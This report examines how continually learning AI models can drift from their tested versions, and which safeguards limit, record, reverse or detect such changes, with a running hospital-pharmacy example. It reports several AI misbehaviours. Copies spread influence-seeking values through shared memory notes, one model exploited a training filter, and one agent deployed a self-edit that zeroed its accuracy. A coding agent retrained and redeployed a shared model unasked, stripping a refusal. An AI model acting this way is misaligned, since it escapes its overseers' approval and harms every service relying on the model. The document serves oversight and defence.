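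The second is reflection. An agent may notice a conflict between two of its instructions, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and reason about which should come first. If it keeps learning, it could save its conclusion and apply it to everything it does later. Subramani and colleagues expect such reasoning to replace several values with one simpler and broader value, much as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. The result could be an improvement, such as more concern for animals, or something almost everyone would find appalling.

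Researchers disagree about how much reflection would change an agent's goals. *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, the fifth post in the series, reports a survey of AI safety researchers. Eight of nine expected agents based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to change the goals significantly in the first systems able to do most paid work. The survey is too small to show what the field believes, but it does show that people who expect agents to reflect on their goals often doubt that the goals will change significantly as a result.

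Third, if many copies share a memory or a stream of weight updates, one copy can influence the rest. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that some values would spread better than others. A copy that aims to influence the future has a reason to pass on that aim, for instance by leaving a note in the shared memory, while a copy that aims only to complete its current task does not.

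Tests at release could easily miss such a value because it would start out rare. If it appeared in one run in 1,000, a test of 300 runs would have a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Evaluators would also struggle to recreate a memory that had built up over months, with each note influencing the next. Redwood Research called the risk speculative in 2025 because it knew of no clear examples. In some cases, chatbot personas have spread indirectly by persuading users to post prompts that help others call up the same persona.

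### Reasons to expect smaller changes

Subramani and colleagues consider all these risks much more severe if updates can carry a model arbitrarily far from its tested version and nobody can read what it has learned. Limiting the size of updates would address the first problem. Storing what the system learns as text would address the second, since staff could read the file and delete bad entries. Subramani and colleagues expect tests at release to remain fairly informative for systems built this way.

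Storing what an agent learns as text also has a weakness, because an agent can copy files to start new agents much more easily than it can copy a large model's weights. Text may also be insufficient for the hardest work. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that inventing whole new fields would require changes to the weights, if language models can do it at all. If developers of open models release more capable systems that learn without limits, their competitors may feel pressure to do the same.

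Better character training, which teaches a model stable values and habits, could make the model's goals harder to change. A developer could repeat a little of this training before each daily release. *Angles of Attack for Continual Learning Safety*, another post in the series, also takes seriously the possibility that agents will reflect only on strategies, or that good initial training will give them goals that survive reflection.

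Continual learning could improve safety. A readable memory would give monitors something to check besides the model's actions and written reasoning. An agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, if it was honest. Developers could also correct misbehaviour soon after it appeared in a new situation, without waiting for the next major release. Subramani and colleagues caution that a method that teaches a system new skills well may not work as well for teaching it to behave.

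## Limiting, recording and reversing updates

A test at release covers only the version of the model that exists at the time, but an organisation can limit how far later versions move from it, record each change, and restore an earlier version when something goes wrong. There is experimental evidence for some of these safeguards, while others come from ordinary software practice and are still mostly proposals for models that keep learning.

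| Safeguard | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep changes in a removable adapter | Less capacity than the full weights, slightly slower answers | Detaching it restores the base model exactly, but it can weaken refusals while attached |
| Reset on a schedule | Useful learning disappears too | Good for image models, thin for language models |
| Cap the distance from the base model | May block the learning that the update is for | Experiments on small models, with mixed results |
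| Screen the training data | Staff time, loss of useful examples | Experiments show gains, some of them small |
| Test before each persistent update | Prompts, marking and delay | Experiments with agents, and simulations |
| Log versions and data | Storage, longer retention of sensitive data | Mostly proposed |
| Keep a tested version to return to | Storage and upkeep | A documented rollback at OpenAI |

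### Adapters, resets and caps

An update stored in an adapter can be removed, but it can still do harm while it is attached. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, an adapter trained only on school mathematics severely weakened the model's refusals. Some teams merge a finished adapter into the base weights, which makes answers slightly faster, but they can't simply detach it later. The pharmacy would do better to keep its shorthand adapter separate and attach it only for its own requests, so that a fault doesn't affect other wards.

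Scheduled resets kept image models from collapsing on long streams. They remove damage that nobody has noticed, but they also remove every useful update, so they suit material that a model can relearn quickly. They do not prevent harm between resets. If a fault appeared the day after a monthly reset, a model with 1,000 requests a day would answer about 29,000 requests with the fault before the next reset. The fault would also return if the same bad notes went back into the training data.

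A cap limits how far an update can move the model's answers from the base model's. KL divergence is a better quantity to cap than the size of the weight change because it predicted forgetting better in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Developers can penalize divergence during training or block the release of any model that exceeds the cap. A penalty can be too strict, as when one stopped Kaczér and colleagues' model from learning swapped arithmetic.

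Staff should measure each version's distance from the base model rather than from the previous version, because small changes add up. Suppose the model gives a wrong dose with a probability of 1 per cent, and each update raises the log-odds of that answer by 0.1. If we count only right and wrong as outcomes, the KL divergence between consecutive versions never exceeds 0.00125, so each update looks negligible. After 50 updates, however, the probability of the wrong dose is 60 per cent. The divergence from the base model is now 0.86, which would probably exceed a cap on total divergence if staff measured this question alone. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, with the other 999 answers unchanged, it would be less than 0.001. A cap therefore can't replace tests of the most important answers.

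### Screening and gating

Screening limits what the model can learn from. Giving repeated phrases less weight in the loss kept the agents at Kuaishou closer to the base model, and mixing in selected harmless examples reduced emergent misalignment. However, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that lowering the share of misaligned training examples made models only slightly, though measurably, more honest. It also found that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection when agents' behaviour shifted over time, so they can't replace screening.

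A filter can itself have side effects. Cursor found that Composer exploited one by making broken tool calls. Reading every note by hand avoids some of these problems, but at one minute per note, a pharmacist would need 83 hours to read 5,000. The pharmacy could instead read a sample, use software to remove patients' names from every note, and reject any note that states a dose.

Some of the most direct evidence supports testing each persistent update before deploying it. Luo and colleagues trained agents on household tasks and found that those that kept only checked updates did far better than those that kept every update.

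*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) builds such a check into an agent's routine. The agent works with fixed weights during the "day" and examines itself at "night", the paper's term for the time between periods of work. At the start of each night, the agent has a set of practice tasks it has run on its current weights and a log of every prompt, reply, action and response from the environment. It can look at the internal states behind a reply to find the cause of a behaviour. It can then run the old and edited weights on the same tasks with the same random seeds, so that chance affects both alike. By the end of the night, the agent either edits its weights or leaves them unchanged.

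The only outside signal in that loop is whether the agent completed a task, so the agent could become less honest or refuse less often without anyone noticing. The agent also runs the comparison itself. In tests by Fan and colleagues, one of the smaller models submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy to zero. A fixed threshold that the model could not override would have blocked that edit.

Commercial platforms have begun to offer gates of this kind. In a November 2026 blog post, Microsoft described how customers of its Foundry platform can use regression tests, which check that earlier abilities still work, to control how agent updates reach users. Another part of the platform proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model. That part and the training options were still in preview, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production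 Agents* (2026). Microsoft also says that an agent can lose accuracy without any change to its code, because new kinds of requests expose gaps. The pharmacy should therefore rerun its tests periodically, even if it has changed nothing.

### Records, and a version to return to

When an answer turns out to be wrong, staff need to find out which version of the model gave it and what that version had trained on. For each version, a log would record:

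- the base model and the earlier version, if any, from which training started
- the training data, or references that lead to them
- the settings and random seeds
- the test results, and who approved the release
- the dates in service, with the version number stored beside every answer

A single adapter takes little storage, but the total adds up across many. A supplier that kept 30 daily versions for each of 10,000 users, at 80 megabytes per adapter, would need 24 terabytes. A log of training data is also a second copy of the data, including patients' details, so the hospital has to restrict access to it and decide when to delete it.

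A customer whose supplier hosts the model can't inspect the weights but can check for unannounced changes. MINT's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026), an edition of a research newsletter, cites a method by Leshin and colleagues that identifies a model by its answers to a fixed set of prompts. Related commercial tools aim to detect fine-tuned, swapped or compressed models. A change in the model's answer about one drug's dose could go undetected if none of the prompts covered it.

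OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, even though the previous version was available. The pharmacy should rehearse a rollback before it needs one. The saved version has to include the document store, the system prompt and the settings, because nobody has tested an old adapter with a new store. A rollback can also restore old mistakes. If the last tested version predates the change to drug K, staff have to put the 30 mg limit back in before anyone uses the model. A rollback doesn't correct wrong answers that staff have already copied into patients' records, and staff can find those answers only with the log.

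### Why subtracting an edit can fail

A direct edit adds a change Δ to a weight matrix W, so subtracting Δ should restore W if the exact values of Δ were saved. A single ROME edit takes little space to store because Δ is one column multiplied by one row. For a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 weights, that means storing 18,432 numbers instead of almost 59 million.

Without the stored change, the obvious alternative is to edit the old answer back in, but this can restore the answer without restoring the weights. In the worked example of ROME, the edit changed the second row of the matrix from (0, 1) to (0.4, 2.6), so that the key (1, 1) returned 3 instead of 1 in its second output. Suppose a new search for the old answer stops at 1.5 because the model already gives the old dose at that point. The same formula produces the row (0.1, 1.4). The edit looks reversed on the edited question, but the common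 key (1, 0) now returns 0.1 instead of its original 0, and the rare key (0, 1) returns 1.4 instead of 1.

Reversing an edit can also break later ones. Suppose the first edit stays in place and a second one makes the rare key, which belongs to drug L, return 5. That changes the row from (0.4, 2.6) to (0.4, 5). Subtracting exactly the first edit, (0.4, 1.6), leaves (0, 3.4). Drug L now returns 3.4 instead of 5, because the second edit was calculated with the first in place.

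Subtracting an edit may not restore the original weights exactly, because of rounding. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, and subtracting 0.003 afterwards gives about 0.996. The safest way to remove one edit from a series is to load the saved base weights and make the remaining edits again, preferably in one batch. This requires a list of the edits, a copy of the base model (about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights) and a new round of tests.

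### Detecting edits that nobody recorded

An organisation that downloads a model from a public site may not know whether someone has edited it, possibly to plant false information. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested whether software can detect edits. The researchers attempted 1,000 edits for each combination of two models (GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both already old), four editing methods and two sets of facts. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish successfully edited facts from unedited ones.

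The classifier used the last layer's internal state at the end of a question and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. Edited models tend to be unusually confident about an edited fact. The internal states for edited and unedited facts separated clearly after ROME edits and somewhat less clearly after MEMIT edits. MEND and MALMEN, which use a second network to compute the change, produced subtler differences. MEND also raised the model's confidence in unedited facts. The probabilities for edited and unedited facts were closest together after MALMEN edits, which may make those edits the hardest to detect.

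A buyer has no list of known edits on which to train a classifier. The team therefore made its own edits in a related model built on the same foundation, trained the classifier on those and applied it to the suspect model. The classifier kept its performance when used this way. It still examines one fact at a time, so a buyer has to know which facts to check. A hospital could check the drugs on its list. If it checked 300 unedited limits and the classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, a pharmacist would have 15 false alarms to look up.

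The study left out changes made by ordinary fine-tuning. It also left out edits stored in add-on modules, because removing the module undoes them. Detecting an edit doesn't reveal what the model answered before it. The mask that Holmov and colleagues trained can often recover that answer, but it does not restore the original weights.

Auditors can also look for changes in behaviour with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an argument by Fornasiere and colleagues that oracles work well for behaviour that came from one identifiable fine-tuning step, because an earlier version of the model without that behaviour exists. Behaviour that emerged in the original training, or that several later stages produced together, is harder to detect. An oracle reused for many variants of a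 model also has the same blind spots in every audit. Behaviour learned through hundreds of small updates may be similarly hard to detect, unless the model's owner has kept the version it started from.

### An agent that replaced its own model

These safeguards assume that people decide when a model trains. In September 2026, the security research company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes experiments where a coding agent made that decision itself.

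In a self-hosted system, one copy of an open-weight model powered the coding agent, and another powered an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented query language. At first, the application got none of the test requests right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, the weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new model.

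The agent traced the wrong outputs to the shared model, trained it further and deployed the new version. Both the application and future copies of the agent then ran on the new weights.

The environment strongly affected whether agents proposed fine-tuning. They did so more often when they had access to weights and training tools, and less often when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular had supplied everything the agent needed, so the experiments show that this can happen in such a system but provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary maintenance.

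In one of Irregular's experiments with such an update, the retrained model learned sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the original source. In another, the training removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model. A team that had asked to repair one application would have had no reason to test the others.

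According to Irregular, training and deployment may each be legitimate, but together they can produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. It recommends controls on two points: whether changing the model is within the scope of the task, and how the organisation evaluates and approves the result. If the pharmacy used a coding agent for maintenance, it could apply this with four permissions:

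- The agent may read and change the application's code, prompts and tests.
- It may propose training, but a person decides whether to start it and approves the data.
- It may not write to the folder that holds the weights in service.
- Only a separate account, which the agent can't use, may release a new model, and only after the release tests.

Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, an entry in a security vendor's catalogue of risks, proposes similar measures: write protection, integrity checks, versioning, and an audit and approval for every change. An integrity check computes a short code from the weight file and compares it with the code of the approved version. Changing even one weight changes the code, so the check would reveal a replaced model at once, but not what the replacement had learned. These measures are untested proposals, but they require few resources. Running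 the agent and the application on separate copies of the weights would also keep a change to one copy from affecting the other.

### Who answers for a changed model

Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Another company that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires developers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in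 November 2025, so the text now in force may differ.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is one-third of the original training compute. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token. If the pharmacy's 8-billion-weight model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of its training compute is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Training on a million tokens of notes takes about 5 × 10¹⁶, about five million times less. The threshold therefore spares small users a heavy burden, but it also misses direct edits.

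The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. If a supplier's shorthand reader counted as a medical device, its plan might cover monthly retraining on approved notes with a fixed set of tests, but it would not cover an update that made the product recommend doses.

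All three approaches work best when someone can describe the changes beforehand. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, considers what happens when users' everyday work changes the model in ways nobody planned. Today, Wilf-Townsend writes, the laboratories that know most about models also create their abilities and safeguards, which makes them a natural target for regulation. If models learn after release, control passes to users, who have less expertise. They can change the models in lasting ways, but most can't run the tests that would reveal the effects. It also becomes harder to hold developers liable for what they no longer control.

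In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the tool for some time and unintentionally causes it to change until it discriminates illegally against clients. The agent's use caused the harm, but the agent was less able than the developer to foresee and prevent it. The software company had adapted a general tool to an industry with particular risks. Wilf-Townsend does not say which of the three should be liable.

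Responsibility is easier to assign when misuse is deliberate. There is a strong case for holding users responsible if they intentionally change a model to do something illegal, but they may be hard to find or unable to pay. It is also unsettled how much responsibility the developer should bear for a tool that allowed the change.

The same shift weakens several forms of regulation. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to decide which models certain rules apply to, but a model could gain abilities after that calculation. An audit before release would also miss abilities gained later. Some commentators prefer to regulate companies' policies and practices instead of individual models, but Wilf-Townsend notes that this is also less effective if important changes happen after the model has left the company.

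Regulators could respond by requiring continuous monitoring, examining individual users' versions of a model, or restricting how developers let their models change. Monitoring each version could expose private information, and wider liability could discourage people from using the tools. Wilf-Townsend calls predictions about handling such learning speculative because frontier models can't yet learn this way. He also acknowledges that it may turn out to be little more than better memory.

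Who can control updates depends largely on where the learning takes place. A supplier that hosts every customer's adapter can cap, test and reset them, so the party with the expertise can also keep control. The pharmacy runs an open-weight model on its own servers, where the original developer can do none of this. If a software company supplies the shorthand adapter, the contract should settle who may start training, who tests the result, who keeps the log and who can order a return to the previous version.
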